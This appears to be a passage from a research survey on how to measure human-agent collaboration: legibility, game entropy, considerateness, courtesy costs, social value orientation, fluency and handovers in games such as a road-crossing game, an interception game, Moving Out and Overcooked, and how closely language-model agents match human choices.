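Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups stood close together, people recognised the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, the type of motion made no difference. Legible motion did not reliably reduce the time for the whole order, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess.

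Afterwards, participants tended to rate the legible motion as the more predictable of the two, even though the robot had used the straight path in the practice round. Ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at 0.91. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people had come to believe they had expected whatever was easy to work with. They then asked 16 people online to picture the motion before seeing it, with no cup to identify, and about 70% of the choices favoured the straight path. To measure whether people can foresee a movement, researchers should therefore ask them before it starts.

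In the crossing game, players can exaggerate only with their speed, for instance by braking earlier than they need to. Braking loses them points, so signaling clearly has a drawback there too.

### Game entropy

To measure how early the outcome becomes clear, Yang and colleagues use the network that forecasts the three possible endings of a crossing game. From its probabilities they calculate game entropy, which is the uncertainty of the forecast in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An ending with probability *p* would bring log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise if it happened, and entropy is the average surprise over the three endings:

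*h* = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(1/*p*₂) + *p*₃ log₂(1/*p*₃)

If the network gives 0.80 to the pedestrian passing first, 0.15 to the car passing first and 0.05 to a collision, the entropy is

0.80 × 0.322 + 0.15 × 2.737 + 0.05 × 4.322 ≈ 0.88 bits

Equal forecasts for all three endings give the maximum of 1.58 bits, and certainty gives 0.

Yang and colleagues sorted the 3,456 human games by total score, dividing the possible range without a collision into three equal bands, and then compared how entropy changed over the course of play:

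| Games | Total score | Typical play | Game entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best** | about 117 to 150 | one player holds speed while the other accelerates through | falls quickly |
| **Middling** | about 83 to 117 | both accelerate, then one brakes | falls in the middle of the game |
| **Poor** | 50 to about 83 | both accelerate, then both brake before one passes | falls in the middle of the game |
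| **Collisions** | −250 | neither gives way | stays high until late |

They also measure cumulative entropy, the area under the entropy curve over the whole game. A game that stayed at 1 bit for six seconds would have a value of 6. Their threshold for a high-quality game is 5.27, the average of the 75th percentile for the best games and the 25th percentile for the middling games. Over the mean human game length of 6.2 seconds, that threshold works out to an average of 0.85 bits, close to the entropy of the 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 forecast.

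The threshold thus separates very good games from middling ones. Collisions played no part in setting it, so it does not indicate whether a game was free of them. Yang and colleagues derived it from the same human games that it describes, so its accuracy on new games is unknown.

### What the entropy figure depends on

Yang and colleagues soften the network's forecasts here as they did in the open-loop test, with a divisor of 4 called the temperature. Softening raises the entropy of a raw forecast of 90%, 8% and 2% from 0.54 bits to 1.47, which is close to complete uncertainty. For the softened forecast to reach 80%, 15% and 5%, the raw one has to give about 99.9% to a single ending. The threshold of 5.27 therefore applies only to this network at this temperature, and another research team would have to set its own.

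The network also receives exact positions and speeds, while a player sees two moving pictures and may be more or less certain than the network's predictions suggest. Yang and colleagues did not ask the players whom they expected to cross first. Pausing some games to ask would show whether game entropy tracks what people can foresee.

Cumulative entropy grows with the length of the game and never falls. At an average of 0.85 bits per second, a five-second game ends at 4.25 and an eight-second game at 6.8, on opposite sides of the threshold. A game that ends in a collision after four seconds at 1.2 bits per second would total only 4.8 and count as predictable. This is also a problem for an agent that uses the total while playing. The social-norm prompt describes a total above 5.27 as a deadlock that calls for clear action, but in a long game the total can stay above that level after the players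 have settled who goes first. Average entropy per second would avoid the dependence on length, and current entropy would be a better sign of a deadlock.

Game entropy describes the pair, because the forecast uses both players' movements. An agent that behaves the same way every time will have higher game entropy with a hesitant pedestrian than with a decisive one. To compare two agents, researchers need to pair them with the same people, or at least similar groups, from the same starting conditions.

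The measure is less informative when an agent has been trained to keep it low. Yang and colleagues trained two agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The first was rewarded only for its progress and score. The second was also penalised for cumulative entropy above 5.27 and for other departures from the social norms. Its cumulative entropy fell to about 2.5 during training, while the first agent's stayed high. So an agent can learn to make games more predictable by the network's standard. The scores are better evidence that this was useful, because they don't depend on the network. In games against other programs, the second agent had the highest total score of the ten tested. But it was also rewarded for both players' points, so we can't tell how much the entropy penalty contributed.

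Low entropy doesn't distinguish a good outcome from a bad one. A forecast that gives 99% to a collision is as certain as one that gives 99% to a safe crossing. An agent that always rushes can also make the outcome clear early, if its partner sees that it won't slow down and so gives way. In the training runs, the agent that pursued only its own score was aggressive, but its games stayed uncertain, probably because many of its opponents pushed ahead too. With more timid partners, such an agent could get the same entropy as one that always gave way early. Distinguishing the two requires measuring how much each player weighs the other's payoff, which Yang and colleagues express as an angle called social value orientation (SVO).

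## Measuring considerateness

Researchers measure considerateness in three ways. They count how often an agent interferes with what its partner is doing, compare how well the partner does with that agent and with another, or estimate from the agent's behaviour how much weight it gives to the partner's payoff. Suppose a person in the interception game is heading for a 12-point target and the agent gets there first. The interference count rises by one. Unless the person quickly catches something else, they score 12 points fewer than they would have with an agent that stayed away. An observer might also conclude that the agent gives the person's points no weight, but the agent may have had no information about where the person was going.

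### Five agents in the interception game

Mayer and colleagues built five agents to find out which kinds of consideration people value. All five plan up to three catches ahead. They drop a plan only for one worth at least 20% more, because people in pilot studies found agents that switched more readily erratic. Ignorant plans without regard to the person's clicks, while Omit avoids the person's targets. The remaining three start from Omit and concede something more:

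- Divide considers only targets it can catch in the half of the field where the person isn't.
- Delay pauses before choosing each new target, for about as long as the person has recently been taking to choose.
- Bottom-Feeder goes for the least valuable targets, which leaves the best ones to the person.

Each of the 287 participants played with two of the agents. They played one three-minute round with each agent when the field held at most 5 targets, and another when it held up to 15. The agents' names and colours changed between the two settings so that participants would judge them afresh. After each pair of rounds, participants chose the agent they preferred.

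To measure interference, Mayer and colleagues counted steals, in which the agent catches a target that the person had marked first. The Ignorant agent stole the most, as expected from its design. The count works well here because a click shows what the person intends to do. At a crossing, researchers would have to infer intent from changes in speed. Even in the interception game, the count misses cases where the person sees the agent coming and never clicks. It also doesn't measure help, such as constructive interdependence, where one partner's action enables a useful action by the other.

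The Ignorant agent scored more points than any other agent at both target densities, and its human partners scored fewer than those of any other agent. With 5 targets, people scored highest with the Delay agent, followed by Divide. With 15, they scored highest with Bottom-Feeder, but the differences were smaller.

### Why Omit cost the team so little

Ignorant's advantage almost disappears when the two scores are added together. With 5 targets, Ignorant's teams had the highest total, just ahead of Omit's. With 15 targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

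Omit gives up points that its partner then collects. Suppose the person is heading for a 12-point target and an 8-point target is nearby. If the agent takes the 12, the person has travelled for nothing and may be too late for the 8. If the agent takes the 8 instead, the team gets 20. The agent scores lower, but the person's score rises by at least as much.

This works less well when targets are scarce, because the agent may have nothing worthwhile left to chase. Also, if the person clicks on a target that will leave the field before they can reach it, Omit still avoids it and nobody gets the points. This may be why Ignorant kept a small lead with 5 targets.

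### What people chose, and what predicted it

People chose the agents in the following shares of their pairings:

| Agent | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignorant** | 20% | 23% |
| **Omit** | 65% | 62% |
| **Divide** | 49% | 68% |
| **Delay** | 50% | 54% |
| **Bottom-Feeder** | 67% | 44% |

Ignorant lost to each of the other four agents at both densities. The order of those four is less certain because, with ten possible pairs of agents, only about 29 people would have compared any particular two. The gap between Bottom-Feeder and Omit with 5 targets is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

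Mayer and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate what drove the choices. For two agents X and Y, it predicts the odds of choosing X from the differences between them:

log(odds of choosing X) = *β*₀ + *β*₁(X₁ − Y₁) + *β*₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

Each numbered term stands for one of five features of a round: the person's score, the agent's score, the absolute gap between the two, the number of steals and how often the players' paths crossed. A negative *β* for a feature means people tended to avoid the agent with more of it. *β*₀ allows for a general preference for whichever agent came first.

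With 5 targets, steals had a clear effect (*β* = −0.75) and the score gap had a smaller one (−0.30). With 15 targets, only the score gap had a clear effect (−0.47). Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect in either condition. People therefore seem to have cared more about whether the two partners had contributed similar amounts than about how many points they got themselves. They were also more tolerant of a gap when they were ahead.

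One interpretation is that people want to matter to the team, and that a partner who scores far more than they do makes their effort look pointless, even if the team does well. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of the score gap, because the agents that produced different gaps also behaved differently. Showing people altered scores after identical rounds would test the idea more directly.

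The model based on these features correctly predicted 62% of choices it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. A model based on people's ratings of the agents reached 84% with 5 targets and 81% with 15. Ratings of how well the agent understood the person's intentions helped predict the choice with both 5 and 15 targets, while ratings of its competence did not. However, people rated the agents just before choosing, so the ratings and choices may partly reflect the same overall impression.

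### Courtesy as a cost the car has caused

*Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* (2024) describes an automated car that changes lanes with plenty of room but makes a faster driver behind it brake. The manoeuvre is safe and legitimate, but the driver may well be annoyed at being blocked, and a count of collisions or near misses would not measure this annoyance.

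Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, had already proposed a way to include such inconvenience in a car's planning. They give the other driver a cost that covers safety, comfort, speed and progress toward the goal. The car's courtesy cost is the amount by which its plan raises that driver's cost above a reference level:

courtesy cost = max(0, driver's cost under the car's plan − driver's cost in the reference situation)

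total cost = car's own cost + *λ* × courtesy cost

The weight *λ* sets how much inconvenience to others counts. If the car had to minimise the driver's whole cost instead, it would also be penalised for delays it did not cause, such as those from a slow lorry ahead, and could become too cautious. The formula gives no credit for making the driver better off than in the reference situation, because Sun and colleagues assume that people mind a loss more than they appreciate a gain of the same size.

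The result depends heavily on the reference. Sun and colleagues considered three: the car isn't there, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. In one simulation, a driver wants to turn right while the automated car approaches from the left. Suppose turning at once would cost the driver 2 and waiting for the car would cost 5. If the reference is an empty road or a helpful car, the courtesy cost is 3 when the automated car goes first. If the reference is a car that keeps its speed, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the courtesy cost is 0. In the simulation, the car let the driver go first under the first two references and went first under the third.

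In other simulations, a higher *λ* made the car leave a larger gap when merging, or merge behind the other driver. It also produced odd behaviour. When an obstacle forced the car to use the oncoming lane, a very courteous version first backed up to block a third car so that the oncoming driver could pass undisturbed, because its formula included courtesy only toward the oncoming driver.

Sun and colleagues also asked whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They fitted two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without, to 100 lane changes on a Californian motorway, then tested both on 53 others. The version with courtesy came closer to the paths people had driven, which suggests that drivers take some account of the inconvenience they cause. The experiment doesn't show that people find a car with the courtesy term more considerate, because no one drove alongside one.

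### Training an agent on its partner's gain

An agent with a courtesy cost tries not to leave its partner worse off. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further and trained agents to benefit their partner. They put one person on a team with four agents in *Honor of Kings*, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. They first asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. The most popular answer was a high most-valuable-player score, ahead of winning. The players also wanted to take part in the action, have highlight moments and collect resources.

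The obvious approach is to reward the agent whenever its partner achieves one of these goals. Gao and colleagues tried this, and the agent followed its partner around for the entire match. It was collecting rewards for things the partner would have achieved anyway, and its team won far fewer matches. They therefore subtracted what the partner could expect to achieve with the original agent:

human gain = partner's expected achievement after the agent's action − partner's expected achievement with the original agent

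Only actions with a positive gain earn the extra reward. Half of the training took place in teams made up only of agents, to preserve their ability to win. The 30 players then tried both agents without knowing which was which:

| | Top 1% of players: original agent | Top 1%: retrained agent | Top 30% of players: original agent | Top 30%: retrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matches won** | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
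| **Most-valuable-player score** | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| **Highlights** | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| **Participation** | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| **Resources** | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

Players gave the retrained agent higher ratings overall, even though they won less often with it. The drop in wins could be chance, since each group had only 15 players, but wins also fell slightly in simulations of 10,000 matches per agent. In one match, the original agent competed with its partner for a monster that yields resources, while the retrained agent left the monster to its partner. Omit makes the same kind of concession in the interception game, but every point the person gains in that game also counts for the team. In *Honor of Kings*, a player can have a highlight moment without bringing the team closer to victory.

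A gain also depends on which agent it is measured against, because any partner looks generous compared with one that takes everything. When there were few targets in the interception game, people scored more with each of the four considerate agents than with Ignorant. In the crossing game, people averaged 68 points with the copy of the social-norm model, more than with the other three copies. Most of the gain over human pairs went to the human partner.

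### Social value orientation as an angle

Neither approach lets an agent estimate, during an encounter, how selfishly its partner is behaving. Social value orientation (SVO) is meant to do this. It comes from psychology, where researchers usually estimate it from how people choose to divide money between themselves and someone else. Engineers have since applied it to traffic. For example, *Smart prediction-planning algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle* (Rong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for drivers' SVO when training a model to predict traffic.

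Yang and colleagues calculate an SVO angle for each player at every moment of the crossing game, using only speeds. They double the pedestrian's speeds to make them comparable with the car's. With *m* for the average speed of human players on this scale, the formulas are:

own reward = exp(own average speed so far + own current speed − *m*)

other's reward = exp(other's average speed so far)

SVO = arctan(other's reward / own reward)

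An angle near 0° means the player is putting their own progress first, and an angle near 90° means they are giving way. If the two rewards are equal, the angle is 45°.

Take an *m* of 3, which is what both players' average starting speeds come to on this scale. Both have travelled at that speed so far. The pedestrian now speeds up from 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second, or 5 after doubling, and the car slows from 3 to 1. If the changes are so recent that the averages have hardly moved, the angles are:

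pedestrian: arctan(exp(3 − 3 − 5 + 3)) = arctan(0.135) ≈ 8°

car: arctan(exp(3 − 3 − 1 + 3)) = arctan(7.39) ≈ 82°

The two angles add up to 90°, which Yang and colleagues treat as the sign of a good match, where one player claims priority and the other yields. A sum below 90° means that both players are pushing ahead, and a sum above 90° means that both are holding back. The sum quickly approached 90° in the best human games but stayed below it in games that ended in a collision.

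### What the angle leaves out

The formula does not include points, intentions or the distance to the crossing. A driver who brakes to let a pedestrian pass therefore gets the same angle, one that looks altruistic, as a driver who brakes because they are distracted or afraid of losing 100 points. A player who yields by holding a steady speed, as people do in the best games, at first looks less altruistic than one who brakes, although holding speed may be just as helpful and loses no points.

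The sum of the angles is simpler than it looks. Two angles between 0° and 90° add up to 90° exactly when their tangents multiply to 1. When we multiply the two tangents, the average speeds so far cancel out:

tan(pedestrian's SVO) × tan(car's SVO) = exp(2*m* − pedestrian's current speed − car's current speed)

So the sum is 90° whenever the two current speeds, on the common scale, average *m*. It is smaller when their average is higher and larger when their average is lower.

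The angles of two players who both travel at the average speed therefore also sum to 90°, even if the players are about to collide. If *m* is 3, players who start even and don't change speed each stay at 45° until they collide at the crossing and lose 250 points between them. The real average is probably higher than 3, since the player who crosses first usually accelerates, but the problem would remain at any value of *m*.

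A higher average would also explain why the sum works well in ordinary games. If *m* were 4.5, the sum would be exactly 90° when one player kept the starting speed and the other went at top speed, which is roughly how people play the best games. The measure can therefore track the quality of human games without showing how much either player values the other's points.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless used it as a training target. One of their two reinforcement learning agents received a penalty for any departure from 90°. The sum settled close to that figure in its games and at about 75° in those of the other, self-interested agent. The players' points are better evidence of how the agents treated their partners. Against other programs, the self-interested agent scored fairly high itself but had a notably lower total, so it did well at its partners' expense.

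### When deference becomes a burden

An agent that always gives way isn't necessarily considerate, because if its partner is also waiting, yielding delays them both. MIT CSAIL's *Predicting people's driving personalities* (2019) points out that self-driving cars tend to be cautious at four-way stops, which creates bottlenecks that other drivers find frustrating and hard to understand.

In the crossing game, two players who start even and brake to a stop each lose about 8 points, and they lose another 17 each getting back to their starting speeds. After stopping, they still don't know who will go first. If *m* is 3 and both players' average speeds so far equal *m*, each has an SVO of about 87° while stationary. An agent judged only by its own angle would therefore look most considerate when it was holding everyone up. The sum of the two angles, 174°, does reveal the problem. Under the social-norm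 prompt, the model should accelerate when the sum approaches 180° early in the game, if it can do so without a collision.

The courtesy cost can also detect a pointless wait if the reference is an empty road, because the waiting car delays the other driver relative to that reference. It misses the wait if the reference is a car that carries on as before, because a stationary car that stays stationary matches that reference and so registers as causing no inconvenience.

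People may also learn to take advantage of a partner that always yields. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (2022) cites earlier studies in which people exploited the caution of automated vehicles. In its own driving simulator experiment, participants heard that the automated cars drove defensively. Their brain activity, and to some extent their behaviour, differed between encounters with these cars and with human drivers. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (2022) treats this as a calculation in which pedestrians step out in front of a cautious car if they value the time saved more than keeping to a social rule. Frequent stops of this kind would leave the car's passengers worse off, but a measure based only on the pedestrian's gain would count them as considerateness.

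Deference can also make an agent less useful as a teammate. Bottom-Feeder was the most popular agent in the interception game when there were 5 targets. When there were 15 targets, people chose it in only 44% of its pairings and rated it less competent than any other agent, including Ignorant. With so many targets, its partner could see it passing up valuable ones that nobody else was going to catch.

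## Sharing the work: waiting, handovers and who goes first

Suppose two teams each deliver four soups in a round of Overcooked. In one team, each cook makes two. In the other, the person makes all four and has to keep walking around an agent standing in front of the pots. Both teams earn 80 points, so researchers need a record of who did what, and when, to tell them apart.

### Idle time, overlap and delay

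Researchers who study robots that work next to people use four measures of time to assess fluency, which is how well the partners' actions mesh. The roboticist Guy Hoffman set out these measures in 2019. Human idle time is the share of the task during which the person does nothing, and robot idle time is the same for the robot. Simultaneous activity is the share during which both are working. The delay between turns is the total time between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next, divided by the length of the task.

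Suppose a person folds boxes and a robot fills them, and two boxes take 20 seconds:

| Seconds | Who | Step |
|---|---|---|
| **0–5** | Person | folds the first box |
| **7–13** | Robot | fills the first box |
| **9–14** | Person | folds the second box |
| **15–20** | Robot | fills the second box |

The person works for 10 seconds and the robot for 11. Both are working from second 9 to second 13. The first box sits empty for 2 seconds before the robot starts on it, and the second for 1. The four measures are:

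human idle time = (20 − 10) / 20 = 50%

robot idle time = (20 − 11) / 20 = 45%

simultaneous activity = 4 / 20 = 20%

delay between turns = (2 + 1) / 20 = 15%

If the robot started on each box as soon as it was ready, the delay would fall to zero, but the job would still take 19 seconds. A robot can therefore become much more fluent without the team finishing much sooner.

People seem to mind their own waiting more than the robot's. Hoffman compared the measures with people's impressions by asking viewers of online videos to judge how fluently a simulated person and robot took turns handling objects. Their judgements were related to human idle time and delay, but not clearly to robot idle time or simultaneous activity. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 people sorted materials with a robot themselves. They found the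 work more fluent and engaging when both partners acted at once than when they took turns, mainly because they spent less time idle.

However, low human idle time is not always a good sign, since the person who makes all four soups is hardly ever idle. In that case the problem would show up in the robot's idle time, but that measure can also count against a considerate agent, such as the Delay agent in the interception game, which paused on purpose to keep pace with its partner. Both measures also count any movement as work, so a robot that carried the same box back and forth would have no idle time.

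### Waiting with a heavy load

Someone holding one end of a sofa is busy but may make no progress until a partner takes the other end. *Moving Out* includes many situations like this. Two partners move objects to a goal area through a simulated space with walls and narrow passages. One partner can carry a small object alone, a medium object moves faster with two, and a large one needs both.

Its waiting time measure adds up the periods in which one partner is holding a medium or large object and needs the other's help. A second measure, action consistency, shows how well their efforts combine once both have hold of the object. With *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the two forces and *d* for the direction of the line between the partners, it is the average over time of

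|(*f*₁ + *f*₂) · *d*| / (|*f*₁| + |*f*₂|)

Suppose the partners push along that line with forces of 10 and 6. If they push the same way, the result is 16/16, or 1. If they push against each other, it is 4/16, or 0.25.

As published, the formula counts only the force along the line between the partners, so it misses some good teamwork. Two people at either end of a sofa who both push it sideways would score 0, even though the sofa goes where they want. They would also score 0 if they pushed in opposite directions to turn it in a doorway.

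The experimenters had 32 people play twelve maps with each of two agents, with up to 50 seconds per map. Both agents had learned from recordings of people playing in pairs. One simply imitated them. The other, called BASS, is the agent described earlier that simulates possible actions before choosing one, and it had also trained on recombined recordings. The results with people were:

| | Imitation agent | BASS |
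|---|---|---|
| **Objects delivered, weighted by size** | 39% | 65% |
| **Waiting time** | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| **Action consistency** | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The waiting figures are presumably shares of the playing time, since the formula itself would give seconds.

People delivered more with BASS and also waited less, but more deliveries don't always come with less waiting. The experimenters had also tested the imitation agent with artificial partners trained on other people's games. When real people replaced those partners, deliveries rose from 26% to 39%, while waiting time went from 0.42 to 0.49. The increase in waiting is small enough to be chance, but waiting didn't fall. People may have got more done by working around the agent.

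The experimenters also inspected the games for common failures. The imitation agent often kept hold of an object when it should have handed it over, and BASS reduced the rate of this failure from 80% to 34%. The agent also often failed to come when its partner needed help, and BASS reduced that rate only from 69% to 56%. In one typical case, a person slowly dragged a heavy object while the agent went off to collect smaller ones.

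Waiting time might not reveal this failure if people adapted to it, because the clock starts only when someone takes hold of a heavy object. A person who has learned that the agent won't come may leave heavy objects alone, which lowers waiting time. Researchers can detect this by checking whether deliveries of those objects also fall.

High action consistency doesn't guarantee progress either. In games between artificial partners, the experimenters had BASS choose actions for their consistency as well as for bringing objects closer to the goal. Consistency rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the objects ended up no closer.

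### One onion, from counter to soup

Partners in a kitchen can help each other without holding the same thing at the same time. Biswas and colleagues measure this kind of help by counting cases of constructive interdependence, in which one partner's action makes a useful action by the other possible. To find these cases, they translate each game into a list of simple facts, such as "there is an onion on the counter". Each action requires certain facts to be true beforehand and makes others true or false.

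Suppose a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent picks it up. The two actions form a pair because the second depended on the first. The agent adds the onion to two others in the pot, and once the soup has cooked, one of the cooks puts it in a dish and serves it. The pair counts as constructive because the onion became part of a finished soup.

The pair would not count if the onion never ended up in a delivered soup, if the person later took it back still raw, or if the agent had already held it before the person put it down. These conditions stop two cooks from raising their count by passing an onion back and forth. They also mean that researchers can classify a handover only after seeing what happened to the object.

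Biswas and colleagues also record openings, which are acts such as putting an onion on the counter that the partner could build on. They then check how many of these the agent took up. Their study with people used the two kitchens described earlier, where cooperation is either optional or required. With each soup worth 20 points, the average rewards translate into the following numbers of soups:

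| Agent | Optional: soups | Optional: constructive pairs | Optional: openings ignored | Required: soups | Required: constructive pairs | Required: openings ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HSP** | 2.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 3.0 | 12.1 | 41% |
| **MEP** | 2.5 | 0.9 | 82% | 2.2 | 8.7 | 40% |
| **COLE** | 3.8 | 1.9 | 70% | 2.8 | 11.4 | 38% |
| **FCP** | 1.1 | 1.0 | 98% | 1.8 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between reward and constructive pairs was 0.81 in the kitchen where the layout required cooperation, but only 0.19 in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reasonable guide to cooperation in the first kitchen but not in the second.

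The correlation in the required kitchen is strong largely because every soup requires four constructive pairs. One cook has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving station, so three onions and a dish must cross the counter for each soup. The averages in the table work out to 3.9 to 4.0 pairs per soup for all four agents. In that kitchen, the count therefore adds very little information beyond the reward.

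The count is more informative in the optional kitchen. COLE and HSP earned the same reward there when each played with a copy of itself, but COLE's pairs averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP's averaged 1.8. COLE also did better with people, so the count might have helped a developer choose between the two. It wouldn't always have helped, because FCP had the second-highest count of the four agents with the simulated partner but came last with people.

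### When an ignored onion is a fault

The share of ignored openings probably makes the agents look less cooperative than they were. A person may put an onion on the counter as an offer or just to free their hands to fetch a dish, and both count as openings. Many participants were new to the game and may have put things down for no particular reason.

The participants judged the agents less harshly. After each of 16 rounds, they rated several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. In the optional kitchen, Biswas and colleagues found an average rating of 3.33 for the statement that the partner had responded to the participant's attempts to work together. That is slightly but reliably above the neutral 3, even though the agents had ignored most of the openings. Some participants preferred to work independently and may not have noticed or minded that the agent left their onions where they were.

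Working separately can also be efficient. In the optional kitchen, passing onions across the counter saves time only if the partner picks them up. Otherwise, the cook could have used that time to make a soup alone. The best team of a person and COLE in this kitchen delivered six soups with fewer than four constructive pairs. The best teams in the required kitchen also delivered six, but needed about 24 pairs.

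A training experiment also raises doubts about how much passing helps. Biswas and colleagues gave three of the agents a bonus for each constructive interdependence, on top of the usual reward for soups. The agents learned to produce more constructive interdependencies, and their reward for soups stayed about the same. Biswas and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can learn to cooperate without performing worse. But they didn't perform better either, so in these runs the extra cooperation seems to have been about as useful as working alone.

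The tests with the scripted partner are clearer evidence of a fault, because we know what that partner is offering. If the agent had followed the partner's plan of passing onions, the two would have produced 4.4 constructive pairs in COLE's test and 6.6 in MEP's, but they produced only 0.60 and 0.83. HSP and FCP produced none, and their teams earned nothing, so we can't explain their behaviour as an efficient choice to work alone.

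A low count therefore seems to be a fault when the partner is clearly offering help and the team does worse because the agent doesn't accept it. When both cooks are busy and steadily making soups, a low count may only mean that they have divided the kitchen between them. The count also leaves out help given by staying out of the way, as with the Omit agent in the interception game, which was a popular partner even though it never handed anything over.

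### Who goes first

The layout of the required kitchen determines who fetches and who cooks, but at a crossing without lights, the players have to work out who goes first as they approach. Yang and colleagues found that in games without a collision, the order in which people passed varied with who had the better start.

They varied two kinds of advantage, starting position and starting speed. When position favoured the pedestrian, the pedestrian started 14 metres from the crossing instead of 15, and the car 32 metres away instead of 30. When speed favoured the pedestrian, the pedestrian started at 1.8 metres per second instead of 1.5, and the car at 2.4 instead of 3. The car received matching advantages in other games.

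Starting position was more strongly associated with how the games ended than starting speed was (0.25 versus 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a complete one). Players can reach top speed in about a second, so an advantage in starting speed shrinks quickly. If both players accelerate from the start, a pedestrian with the position advantage arrives about 0.7 seconds before the car, while one with the speed advantage arrives only 0.2 seconds before it. If neither player changed speed, those leads would be 1.3 and 4.2 seconds.

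The car was also more likely to pass first when the two started even. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrian losing more points in a collision. That is plausible, but the pedestrian always had the larger penalty, so the experiment can't separate its effect from people's habit of being careful around cars when they walk on real streets. Swapping the penalties in some games would have shown which mattered more.

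Yang and colleagues call sensitivity to these differences advantage awareness. Their advantage rule has two parts. The first, the social-norm prompt's advice for the opening second, is to accelerate with a head start and otherwise hold speed. The second applies later in the game, when the car may be more assertive and the pedestrian should be readier to yield. The second part matters most when the players start even, because under the opening advice both would hold their speed and collide.

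Without the advantage rule, copies of the language model scored lower when they played against themselves. Some of these copies had still learned from prompts that included another norm, such as keeping the two SVO angles adding up to about 90°. Adding the advantage rule markedly improved their scores.

The wording of the SVO norm suggests why. Under it, one player should be assertive and the other accommodating, but it doesn't specify which. Two copies that follow it can both accelerate after holding back and then both brake after pushing ahead, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Each copy is told whether it is playing the car or the pedestrian, but only the advantage rule gives it a reason to act differently in the two roles.

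This also helps explain why the advantage rule seemed less important in the open-loop test. A recorded person has already either pushed ahead or given way, so the model only has to fit in with the role its partner has taken. The problem is probably also less severe with live human partners than in self-play, because they rarely hesitate at exactly the same moments as the agent. But two self-driving cars with the same software could face it whenever they met.

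People can also take complementary roles when neither has an advantage. On one map in *Moving Out*, the partners can start with any of several large objects that are equally far away, and they need each other to carry one. In the recorded games between people, one player often set off toward an object and the other followed immediately. Agents trained on those recordings also agreed on an object quickly. Agents trained only by reward tended to move about until one happened to grab an object, and then the other came to help. Following a leader works well when both partners want the same objects moved, but at the crossing each player would rather go first.

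The advantage rule suits the people who played the crossing game, but it may not be a good rule for real streets. It favours the car because the car has less to lose in a collision. At marked crossings, many traffic laws instead give priority to the pedestrian, who is more likely to be hurt. A self-driving car that applied the advantage rule there might quickly settle who goes first, but it would do so by making pedestrians wait.

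## Measuring whether an agent behaves like a person

Researchers test naturalness either by comparing an agent's recorded behaviour with that of people doing the same task, or by asking a partner or onlooker whether the agent is a person. An agent can pass one test and fail the other. A self-driving car might brake as often as human drivers do, but its passengers could still notice that it always starts braking at the same distance from a red light. A pedestrian who meets a car for six seconds may be unable to tell that a program is driving it, even if the records of a thousand crossings would make this obvious.

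### The same moments, the same choices?

Yang and colleagues compared language models with people at each moment in their open-loop test. They sorted the target speeds that the models gave into accelerating, holding and braking, and set these beside what the person had done. As mentioned earlier, DeepSeek's share of holding fell from 66.5% under the plain prompt to 43.6% under the social-norm prompt, against one third in the balanced human sample. Under the social-norm prompt, four of the models chose as follows:

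| | Accelerate | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| **Gemini** | 35.4% | 29.3% | 35.3% |
| **GPT** | 29.5% | 37.2% | 33.3% |
| **DeepSeek** | 25.0% | 43.6% | 31.4% |
| **Doubao** | 34.8% | 43.8% | 21.4% |

The fifth model, Llama, still braked more than people did, at 42.9% of the moments.

Similar proportions don't show that a model made the same choices as people in the same situations. Suppose a person accelerates early in a game, holds speed in the middle and brakes near the crossing. In the same three positions, a model brakes, accelerates and holds. Both made each choice once, but they never agreed. DeepSeek's shares in the table could occur with any level of agreement from 0% to about 90%.

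Because the sample is balanced, a model that ignored the situation would agree with people about a third of the time, whatever its favourite choice. A more informative score would count only the agreement above that level:

agreement beyond chance = (share of matching choices − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

A model that matched people at 60% of the moments would score 0.4. Yang and colleagues drew flow diagrams showing how each human choice maps onto the models' choices, but they give only the total percentages.

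Gemini's results under the plain prompt show why the totals are not enough. It was already the model closest to the human proportions, accelerating at 33.7% of the moments, yet its collision figure was higher than that of the people it replaced. It probably accelerated about as often as they did, but at worse moments.

Complete agreement would not be a sensible target either, because each recorded choice is what one person did once, and someone else in the same position might have chosen differently. To judge a model's agreement with people, we would need to know how often people agree with each other. Yang and colleagues also want the social-norm model to depart from average human play. They report that the model broke deadlocks by clearly accelerating or braking, where holding speed would have prolonged them.

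### Comparing whole movements

Comparing an agent's choices one at a time misses how its movements unfold. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares whole movements with human ones, using a simulated hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, twirls a pen or moves a ball. The hand has no partner, but researchers could compare movements in shared tasks the same way.

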